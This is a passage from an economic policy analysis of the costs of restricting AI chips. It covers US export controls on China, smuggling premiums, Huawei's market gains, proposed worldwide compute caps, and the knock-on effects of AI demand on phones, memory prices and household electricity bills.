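The most careful study of sellers is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines a related control, the US government's blacklists of foreign customers. An American company needs a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed customer, and officials usually refuse. The researchers collected the names of 732 Chinese entities on these lists, about a third of them universities and other institutions. They matched the names to a commercial database of suppliers and their customers, and found 156 American suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022.

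For each listing, they used the supplier's past share price to predict how its shares would move with the rest of the market, then compared the prediction with what happened. Twenty days after the announcement, shares had fallen 2.5% more than predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together the suppliers lost $130 billion. That total is investors' estimate of all the future profit the companies would lose, so it isn't an annual cost.

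Crosignani and colleagues also used company accounts for three years before and after a listing to compare affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% relative to that group, and their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. They cut jobs by 6.6% but didn't significantly cut investment. Banks gave them fewer term loans and charged them more interest. Workers therefore bore part of the cost, along with shareholders.

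Suppliers lost more than the sales that the lists prohibited. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable, or that the US government would list the customer next. Over the following three years, they found no extra customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for these losses.

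Some of the study's choices probably push the estimates up. In the analysis of company accounts, the researchers left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because the first listing of their customer was not the one that hurt their shares most. Including them gives similar but noisier results. Results from trade figures differ from those based on company accounts. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled products to US export records for 2017 to 2021 and did not find the effect they had expected from export controls.

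Non-US companies that supplied the listed Chinese firms gained revenue, so the world lost less than American shareholders did. But those shareholders include ordinary savers. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, finds that American mutual funds holding the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns.

### Why Nvidia lost so little

Nvidia did far better than the average supplier in the New York Fed study. Its largest visible loss came in April 2025, when the licence rule took effect for its H20 chip. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments in one quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its own chip for China.

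Even so, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter was $41.1 billion, 56% more than a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). By late 2026 China hardly mattered to the company's results. In August Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the coming quarter, assuming no data-centre compute sales to China. It reported $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with a gross margin of about 75%. That included $2.4 billion from China, without which Nvidia would still have beaten its forecast by more than $5 billion.

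How much Nvidia would have earned without the controls depends on whether it could have made more chips. In 2023 China and other restricted countries brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If those countries had still accounted for a fifth in the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia would have sold about $26 billion of chips there instead of $2.4 billion. The gap of about $24 billion is an upper limit on the revenue it lost, because for most of this period Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill, and a chip that a Chinese company couldn't buy usually went to an American one. When Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, the controls cost it close to nothing.

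Industry forecasts of lost sales tend to leave this out. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year in August 2025, while he was lobbying for permission to sell there. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that US chip companies would lose 37% of their revenue within a few years if Washington banned all chip sales to China. It made the forecast in a report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' lobby. The controls have never gone that far, so the forecast hasn't had a proper test. It also predates the AI boom, which gave sellers of the restricted chips more customers than they could serve.

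The H20 was different because Nvidia had designed it only for China. Few buyers elsewhere wanted a deliberately weakened chip when they could buy a full-strength one, so when the rule suddenly changed, Nvidia had almost nowhere else to sell its stock.

### What Chinese buyers paid

For most of the first three years of the controls, Chinese buyers willing to use smugglers paid little extra. In late 2025, a server with eight B300 chips, among Nvidia's best, cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in the United States, a premium of perhaps 14%. Renting computing power was cheaper in China than in the United States.

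That changed when enforcement tightened. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route Nvidia servers to China, and Taiwan and Malaysia began investigations. In April four industry sources described the effect on prices to Reuters, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. In June the Financial Times found prices still rising, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the highest price so far.

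| Date | B300 server in China | Same server in the US | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 82% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 100% to 175% |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | About $600,000 | 400% to 500% |

*The November row shows the top asking price, with the US price implied by the reported markup.*

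Traders quoted these prices in an illegal or half-legal market, and the November figure is the highest asking price. US export controls explain only part of the rise, because Chinese customs had also closed the legal route for the H200, memory was getting more expensive everywhere, and demand was surging. Morgan Stanley reported that token use at three Chinese developers grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December and early spring. Still, the price of the same server rose 75% in China between late 2025 and April, compared with only 10% in the US.

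Old chips became more expensive too. Servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 in roughly six months. The A100 had not improved, so the increase was a scarcity rent, which went to the owners of chips already installed.

Buyers of smuggled chips also can't get repairs from Nvidia. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), Gamers Nexus' investigation of the trade, found independent shops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards.

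Prices and quantities in China give a rough check on the elasticity of demand, which the earlier calculations put between 0.5 and 1. Nvidia shipped 44% fewer AI chips there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC, and in April its best server cost 1.82 times the US price. If the smaller supply were the only reason for the premium, the elasticity would be just under 1. But Chinese demand was growing fast. If buyers would have wanted 60% more chips than a year before at the US price, the elasticity would be about 1.8. This is weak evidence, because the price of one server model is a poor measure of prices across the whole market. The higher figure is still plausible, because buyers could turn to Huawei or rent chips abroad. A worldwide cap would remove both options, so 0.5 to 1 remains the better guess for the elasticity under such a cap.

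### Large firms and everyone else

Large Chinese companies had more ways around the shortage. The US government approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200, and several big internet firms each received about 10,000 chips in 2026. James reports that each company's licensed allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A firm needs foreign data centres, or a partner that has them, to make full use of such an allowance.

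Smaller companies could buy on the black market or rent. Some firms that could no longer afford a B300 server looked at renting, for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to The Standard. If that price was for one server, a year's rent came to about a third of the purchase price. By June, Chinese rental rates matched or exceeded American ones. Alibaba and Tencent also raised their cloud prices, which probably passed some of the large firms' costs on to smaller customers.

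The burden on universities is harder to estimate, because what they paid dealers is much less well documented than what companies paid, and for some of them price was not the main obstacle. An American supplier can't legally sell controlled goods to a blacklisted university without a licence, so the university has to find a Chinese substitute, go through a dealer or do without.

Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that a seller called GPU Mart said the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres had caused a surge in B300 sales. Companies that could no longer rent chips abroad presumably turned to buying them for use at home.

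### Who gained

Smugglers and dealers took most of the scarcity rent on restricted chips. At April's prices, a dealer who bought a server at the US price and sold it in China had a margin of about $450,000 to cover costs, bribes, the risk of prison and profit. Tom's Hardware cites reports that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2025. Nvidia received its ordinary price for those chips and none of the markup.

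The US government got a little revenue. A 15% share of one quarter's $50 million in H20 sales would have been $7.5 million, and a 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion of H200s would have raised at most $600 million. The government could have collected far more if China had let the chips in.

Chinese chip makers gained the most in the long run. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000, which gave it 34% of the market, compared with 55% by an earlier count. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Huawei executive Eric Xu claimed that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's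 in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's count for the first half doesn't support that, although Huawei may have passed Nvidia since.

Counting chips exaggerates how much of the gap Chinese companies filled. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 from one year to the next, while Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000. In early 2026 no Chinese chip matched the H200, let alone the B300. Huawei's newest chip, the 950PR, was in limited supply in June, and its software lagged well behind Nvidia's. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese companies had over half the home market by July, but developers still preferred Nvidia for training the largest models.

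Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the shift to continue. Beijing's policies are partly responsible, since it held back H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. But Crosignani and colleagues found the same pattern in the earlier blacklistings, when listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before.

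### How a worldwide limit would differ

Export controls move chips between countries, while a cap on production reduces the total supply. In the earlier example of 100 units at a price of 1, suppose China buys 20 of the units, the elasticity is 1 everywhere, and a control leaves only 10 reaching China, through smugglers. The price in China doubles and Chinese buyers lose 13.9. The other 10 units go to buyers elsewhere, which lowers the price there to 0.89 and leaves those buyers better off by 9.4. Chip makers lose 11.1 from the lower price, and smugglers gain the same amount. The net loss worldwide is only 4.4.

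If a worldwide cap halved production instead, the price would double for everyone. Buyers would lose 69. Permit holders would receive 50 of that, and nobody would receive the other 19. No group of buyers would gain. In reality, American prices didn't fall when the controls diverted chips from China, because demand was growing too fast, but American buyers did get chips sooner than they otherwise would have.

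Nvidia prospered under export controls by selling to other customers. Under a production cap, its income would depend on who received the permits, so its strong results under the controls are a poor guide to how it would do. The H20 write-off is more relevant. If a slowdown took effect without notice, chip makers would be left with stock and purchase commitments for chips they couldn't sell anywhere. The industry now sells more than twenty times as much as in early 2023, so it has much more to write off. Notice of a year or so would avoid most of that loss, although buyers would rush to stock up in the meantime.

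Suppliers dropped customers who weren't on any list, and they would probably do so again under any licensing scheme. A seller that faces large penalties for selling to the wrong buyer has little reason to risk selling to small or unfamiliar buyers. A Plan A supporter guessed that registration and inspection would add a few percent to chip prices, but that estimate doesn't count the customers whom sellers would turn away.

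Smuggling would be harder under a worldwide limit. Dealers could supply China cheaply until 2026 because Nvidia was legally selling millions of chips in other countries. If governments capped production everywhere and tracked the chips, dealers would have to steal from licensed data centres, buy from unregistered factories or trade in old hardware. Prices would then be closer to China's in late 2026 than in 2025, and they would reach that level sooner.

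Huawei and its rivals would gain again only if China stayed outside the agreement. If only the United States and its allies slowed down, Chinese chip makers would be free to expand and, once they had met demand at home, could sell to foreign customers short of chips. A treaty like the one MIRI proposes, or the deal between Washington and Beijing in Plan A, would restrict Huawei too.

The tripling in A100 prices is probably the best guide to the effects of a worldwide limit, because it didn't depend on smuggling or on foreign markets. The servers were already in China, and their value rose when new supply dried up. In China that windfall went to whoever held old servers, including traders. Under a worldwide limit it would go mainly to the five companies that own most AI compute.

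## Trace the cost to embedded and consumer devices

The US aimed its export controls on China at data centres, but in October 2023 they also stopped Nvidia from freely selling its best gaming card there. A measure aimed at AI companies can affect phones, cars, game consoles and factory machinery in two ways. The legal definition of an AI chip may cover chips that people buy for other uses. Even under a narrow definition, a change in AI demand affects what phone makers pay and how fast their chips improve, because the same factories make AI chips and phone processors.

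### Ordinary computers catch up with a threshold

The US government had trouble defining which computers to control in the 1990s, when it required licences to export powerful ones to countries such as China and Russia. It measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1993 it raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop for homes and offices, was fast enough to fall under the controls. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes how Apple used this in an advertisement that called Pentium PCs harmless. The government raised the threshold in January 2000, so the controls covered the G4 for only a few months.

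The threshold reached 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. It was 85,000 by the end of the Clinton administration, The Register (2001) reported, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes an increase to 190,000 in January 2002. The government had to double the threshold about every 15 months from 1993 to 2002.

The export controls had little effect on most people outside the industry. Americans could still buy any computer, and the burden fell on exporters and on foreign customers waiting for licences. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997, after it had loosened the rules. Exporters then had to do much of the work themselves, screening customers and keeping records of who used every machine above 2,000 MTOPS. The industry complained that the controls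 hurt only American business and that MTOPS was a poor measure, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

Each increase in the threshold spared ordinary buyers but also let more powerful machines through. A GAO specialist told Congress that the Clinton administration had not properly considered what this meant for national security. Clinton's officials thought the controls didn't work because foreign buyers could get such computers elsewhere. Lewis adds in *H200* that buyers could combine several weaker chips to get around the threshold.

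A freeze on hardware progress would largely prevent this problem, because ordinary devices would stop getting closer to the threshold. Under a cap on chip numbers or use, devices would keep improving, so regulators would have to keep raising the threshold or accept that it covered more and more people.

### The RTX 4090 and its replacements

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a Total Processing Performance of about 5,285, a third of the H100's score but above the US export-control threshold of 4,800. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that high-end gaming cards need a licence for export to China but can qualify for an exception because Nvidia doesn't design or market them for data centres.

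In December 2023 Nvidia replaced the RTX 4090 in China with the RTX 4090 D, which had 11% fewer processing cores and a performance score just under the export threshold of 4,800. It sold for 12,999 yuan, the same as the original, and ran games about 5% slower, so a Chinese gamer lost about 650 yuan ($90) worth of performance. In 2025, after Washington restricted chips with fast memory, Nvidia cut the memory of the next model, the RTX 5090 D, by a quarter and again kept the price the same. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes companies repeatedly designing chips to fall just under a threshold. This was lucky for gamers, because a card just under the threshold is nearly as good as one that exceeds it.

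Gamers could lose more from competition with AI buyers. IAPS found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and train large models about a third as fast. A dollar spent on gaming cards therefore buys more than three times as much training, ignoring the extra servers, electricity and engineering. Those extras matter a lot, and Nvidia's driver licence forbids using the cards in data centres. But Chinese workshops have been adding memory to gaming cards to run AI, and resellers have been stockpiling them.

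A worldwide cap on AI chips would make gaming cards more attractive to AI companies. If the cap doubled the price of an AI chip, some developers would accept the extra engineering needed to use gaming cards, and gamers would have to bid against them. Cryptocurrency miners bid against gamers in 2021 and drove gaming cards far above their list prices. An exemption for gaming cards wouldn't protect gamers from this competition, and it would give developers a way around the cap.

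General-purpose processors can cross a threshold too. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the US rule applies to any processor above the thresholds, although officials did not list general-purpose processors among its intended targets. Chipmakers now build matrix units for AI into ordinary server processors, which raises the processors' performance scores. A bank or hospital that buys such a processor for its databases may never use that unit.

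### The foundry rule of January 2025

In 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another Chinese customer had ended up in Huawei's AI processors. In January 2025 the US government responded with a rule that chip factories, or foundries, must presume any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. (The nanometre figure is the name of a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) A foundry can drop the presumption if the designer is on a trusted list, which includes most American, Taiwanese and allied companies, or if a trusted company packages the chip and certifies that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.

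Most of the cost fell on Chinese companies that design phone and car chips. TSMC told them it would stop shipping their advanced chips unless approved companies packaged them, so some had to change suppliers at short notice. They could still get chips made, and in May 2025 Xiaomi announced a phone processor with 19 billion transistors, made by TSMC on a 3-nanometre process.

The limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The increases are meant to allow for growth in ordinary chips, but they may not be fast enough. Transistor counts in Apple's phone processors grew about 28% a year, from 3.3 billion in 2016 to 19 billion in 2023, while the limit rises by a third in four years. Taiwan's MediaTek was selling a phone processor with 29 billion transistors in late 2024. Chinese designers of similar chips would reach the limit first,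 and their customers would then get slower phones or phones with foreign processors.

### Phones under the MIRI treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, defines AI chips more broadly than the US rules do. It includes graphics processors, neural processing units and any hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. A neural processing unit is the part of a phone or laptop chip that handles tasks such as speech and face recognition. Deloitte counts hundreds of millions of PCs and smartphones with such AI features.

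Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and they rely on quantity instead. The treaty limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100-equivalents, a total score of 253,184. Manufacturers' advertised speeds show how many ordinary devices it would take to reach that limit.

| Device | Processing score | Number needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent iPhone | 280 | About 900 |
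| Laptop meeting Microsoft's minimum for AI features | 320 | About 790 |
| PlayStation 5 | 329 | About 770 |
| Car with one Nvidia Orin X driving computer | 2,032 | About 125 |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 48 |

No household would come close to the threshold, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody would cross it with a few old game consoles. But chips count as a cluster if they are merely in the same place, so read literally, the text covers a phone warehouse, a car dealer's lot and a large gaming café. It also limits the chips' combined memory to 1,280 gigabytes. A phone's neural unit shares memory with the rest of the phone. If all of that memory counts, 160 phones with 8 gigabytes each would reach the limit, as would 80 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

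The draft is surely not meant to require inspections of phone shops, and it leaves the exact definition to an annex. A minimum score for each chip would exclude all these devices except perhaps the gaming PCs and cars. Under the current draft, though, the cost to consumers depends on the annex, which nobody has written.

Countries that stay out of the treaty would bear a much heavier burden. Members could not sell them even non-AI chips made on 28-nanometre or finer processes without authorisation from the treaty's technical body. Factories have been making 28-nanometre chips since 2011, so the rule covers practically every smartphone processor. The article doesn't mention finished devices, so a non-member might still be able to import phones, but one that assembles phones or cars would need permission to buy the chips. Members would trade these chips freely among themselves, and the drafters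 want that difference to persuade countries to join.

### Plan A's fallback for consumer chips

Plan A initially exempts consumer devices. Its forecasters estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is hundreds of millions of devices, which no government could collect in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines was about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier run, and it used dedicated AI chips.

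The danger grows as people buy more and faster devices. At current growth rates, consumer hardware production would roughly double by the mid-2030s. Plan A suggests governments might then have to cap consumer chips and make companies trade permits for them, redesign the chips so that nobody can train AI on them, or do both. If they did both, redesigned chips would be exempt from the cap. Astral Codex Ten expects at most a brief tax while companies develop the new designs.

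Even a brief tax could be large. Suppose phone buyers would want 20% more phones than the cap allows, the elasticity of demand for phones is 1, and a phone costs $800, of which $150 is the processor. The price would have to rise to $960 for buyers to give up the extra phones. The permit would then cost $160, more than the processor, because raising the processor's price by 20% would add only $30 to the price of the phone and deter few buyers. Manufacturers could reduce the increase by using slower processors, if permits depended on computing power. The government would collect the money and could hand it back.

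Redesigning chips would cost buyers less, if it worked. The RTX 5090 D is an encouraging example, because Nvidia cut its advertised AI speed by 29% and left its gaming hardware intact. But someone with enough money can make up for a 29% cut by buying more cards. In 2021 Nvidia tried to stop cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming cards, and within a month it accidentally released software that removed the limit. Sceptics point out that games and AI both depend on multiplying matrices, so a chip that couldn't do AI arithmetic would be bad at graphics too. Limiting memory and the speed of links between chips is probably the designers' best option, because training needs more of both than games do. A phone could then keep its speech recognition and photo tools, which only run finished models.

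Owners of home workstations have the most to lose. Some buy old server parts because these get cheap after a few years, and a rule that tracked AI chips from manufacture to disposal would close off that supply.

### Who pays for better factories

Narrow definitions would protect phone buyers only if phone chips could keep improving without AI customers. TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. Processes of 7 nanometres and finer brought in about 74% of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. If all the AI accelerators came from those processes, AI customers supplied roughly a quarter of the revenue from them. This estimate leaves out networking chips for AI data centres, and the share has presumably risen in 2026. TSMC's broader high-performance computing category, which also includes processors for laptops and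 game consoles, made up 58% of revenue, and smartphones made up 29%.

Phones have usually adopted new chip manufacturing processes before AI hardware. Apple sold a phone with a 3-nanometre chip in 2023, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which dominated the AI market in 2025, used an improved version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. In 2019, before the AI boom, smartphones brought in about half of TSMC's revenue, and the company still moved from 7 to 5 nanometres in two years. New factories have become more expensive since then, so phone makers might not be able to pay for the same pace today.

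TSMC introduces a new generation about every two and a half years and says its 2-nanometre process runs 10–15% faster than its 3-nanometre process at the same power. Suppose AI customers disappeared, spending on new processes fell by a quarter, and the pace fell in proportion. A generation would then take about 3.3 years, and by a rough calculation phone processors would be 3–5% slower after three years than they would otherwise have been. If better processes were banned completely, phone buyers would forgo a speed gain of 12–18% over the same period. That freeze would hurt them far less than the AI buyers in the earlier example, who would pay 2.9 times as much for computing after three years.

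The MIRI treaty could amount to such a ban. Scher and colleagues hope that its research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, and think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips by their memory and matrix units. That is plausible for finished chips. But the treaty also restricts advances in fabricating "AI-relevant chips", and a finer process can be used to make both kinds. The body that classifies research would have to let TSMC improve its phone chips without also letting it improve AI chips, which seems very hard.

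| Device | Typical process of its main chip | Effect of slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| High-end phones and laptops | 3 to 5 nm | Lose speed and battery life first |
| Game consoles, cheaper phones, car driving computers | 4 to 8 nm | Lose later, since they adopt a process after high-end phones |
| Appliances, industrial controllers, most chips in a car | 28 nm and older | Almost none |

An industrial controller needs a cheap chip that works for twenty years, and old factories whose machines were paid off long ago supply it. Makers of embedded devices would therefore lose the least from a measure that slows only the newest processes. Gwern listed users of embedded processors among the likely losers, but he was proposing to restrict chip factories in general.

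Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, thinks slower progress might even help. He proposes a limit on how densely makers pack transistors, which he expects to cut energy use and costs and let new companies into the market. He gives no estimate of the savings and acknowledges that denser chips brought large gains in energy efficiency. Losing those gains would reduce phones' battery life.

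Consumers might well gain at first from a cap on AI chips, because AI chips compete with phone and laptop processors for advanced factory capacity. If AI customers supply a quarter of the revenue, cutting AI output by 30% would free about 7% of that capacity. The MIRI treaty initially sets no limit on the number of AI chips, but its governing council could impose one. Memory would probably matter more than factory capacity. AI companies have bought so much of it that the head of the laptop maker Framework has warned of the death of personal computing, according to Tom's Guide's *‘Personal computing as we know it is dead’*.

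### Would people give up only AI?

David Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI if governments dismantled the compute supply chain. Critics reply that medicine, finance, science and communications all run on computing, so dismantling the supply chain would set back all of society. Krueger's defenders answer that he wants to stop dangerous AI and doesn't want to shut down every computer.

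Krueger is mostly right about the quality of phones. Apple's 2016 phone processor had about a sixth as many transistors as its 2023 one, and people used phones with the older chip for maps, banking and video calls. Returning to that level would annoy most people but not seriously harm them, although gamers and video editors would mind more.

In 2025, TSMC's advanced processes brought in about three dollars from other chips for every dollar from AI accelerators. If governments closed the factories that use these processes to stop AI, they would also remove most of the world's capacity to make phone and laptop processors, and people buy more than a billion phones a year. Governments could avoid this by keeping the factories open under inspection, as MIRI's treaty would, but then someone could later use them to make AI chips without supervision. Krueger wants the factories gone for that reason.

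Phone makers would have to move to older factories, where they would bid against makers of cars, appliances and industrial controllers, exposing those companies to the slowdown too. In 2021 carmakers left millions of cars unbuilt because they couldn't get enough chips, many of which cost only a few dollars each. They lost the value of those cars, which was far more than the price of the missing chips.

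## Subtract what fast growth already costs others

Limits on chips would cost device buyers something, but so does the current lack of limits. AI companies buy memory from the same factories as phone and PC makers, and electricity from the same grids as households. Memory has become much more expensive, and so has electricity in some places. If a slowdown brought those prices down, the savings would offset part of its cost.

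### How AI memory competes with ordinary memory

Computers hold the data they are working on in fast memory called DRAM. High-bandwidth memory consists of DRAM chips stacked and joined by thousands of vertical connections, which let an AI chip read them much faster. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of both kinds, and much of the same factory space and equipment can produce either. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches to it gives up about three bits of ordinary memory for every bit it gains.

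Memory makers had a good reason to switch to high-bandwidth memory, which used to sell for four to five times the price of ordinary server memory, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. But AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory, and in late 2025 cloud companies began buying far more of it. By June 2026, some ordinary server memory earned more per wafer than high-bandwidth memory, as Zafar reported in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. AI memory was taking factory space from phone and PC memory, and phone and PC makers were bidding against AI companies for what remained.

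In *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), the research firm TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 18–23% in the last quarter of 2025, but they rose 45–50%, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. TrendForce forecast another 90–95% rise for the following quarter. By the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue had risen 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion while shipments grew only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

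At the old price, that quarter's memory would have cost about $44 billion, so buyers paid roughly $155 billion extra. Nearly all of it was scarcity rent for the three big makers. AI companies paid much of this rent. *Memory Prices Soar* (TrendForce, 2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. But if AI companies bought half the world's DRAM, everyone else paid about $78 billion extra in one quarter, more than the $60 billion the world spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Memory makers also contributed to the price rise by cutting investment during a slump in 2022 and 2023.

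### Phones, PCs, cars and small device makers

Micron (2025) announced in December that it would keep its business customers but stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, with the last shipments in February 2026. Rojas (2026) reports that the price of a basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October, more than double the price a year earlier and a record for the nineteenth month in a row. A 32-gigabyte memory kit for a home PC cost about $675 in the United States in late November, according to Pritchard (2026).

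Phone makers are selling fewer phones because memory prices have surged. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) also reports weaker laptop sales. Over nine months, IDC lowered its forecast for 2026 phone shipments from a 0.9% fall to a 16.7% fall, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a compilation written by an AI model. The cheapest phones are affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost.

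Higher memory prices matter less to car buyers. At the price of the PC kit, 16 gigabytes of memory would cost about $340, under 1% of the price of a $50,000 car. The bigger risk for carmakers is failing to get the chips at all, as happened in 2021.

Small makers of industrial equipment face higher prices, longer waits and fewer products to choose from, according to Han (2026) in *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts*. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that large AI and cloud companies have signed three- to five-year contracts covering up to 70% of the big memory makers' capacity. A company that buys a few thousand chips a year is unlikely to get such a contract, so it competes for the remaining capacity.

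In late November 2026 the shortage was still getting worse, but more slowly. TrendForce expected DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter and more slowly through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*. Some cloud companies had cut their orders for server memory, but others quickly took the freed supply, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Flash memory, which stores files, was heading back to oversupply.

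第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that DRAM purchases had slowed slightly, partly because buyers thought US policy might affect the pace of data-centre construction.

### How data centres reach household bills

Data centres can raise household bills by making power scarcer or by requiring new power lines. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Every winning plant receives the auction price, and suppliers recover the cost from all their customers. When plants are scarce, extra demand from data centres raises the price for everyone, including households whose own use hasn't grown. Utilities also build lines and substations for data centres, and regulators usually let them spread part of the cost over all customers.

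Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres caused $29.4 billion, or 46.2%, of the charges in the last four auctions. In the first half of 2026, this accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 total cost of a megawatt-hour of wholesale power. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if suppliers passed on the whole amount. The estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of energy itself or on transmission charges.

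Much of the money pays for data centres that don't exist yet, because PJM bases its auctions on forecasts. Unbuilt projects accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that data centres added to the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, these raise household electricity costs in the peak season by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents.

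### Why some studies find lower bills

Data centres can also make electricity cheaper. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new customer who uses spare capacity helps pay them. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 12.1%.

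Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look as if they lowered prices. To get around this, Watten and colleagues predicted where data centres went from the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres need the cables. The method works only if the 1947 plan has no other connection to today's power prices, after accounting for population and economic output. The plan was also a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went, and another version of the test showed no effect.

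Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, also relied on fibre networks and found the opposite. They compared individual utilities' service areas in the years after the AI boom began. Ten more data centres raised prices by 13%, and a single very large one raised them by 4%. Prices rose more for households than for businesses.

The different dates probably explain part of the disagreement. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before PJM's high auction prices reached customers in June 2025, and they warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result. According to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that prices tended to rise less in states with growing demand, except in the PJM region.

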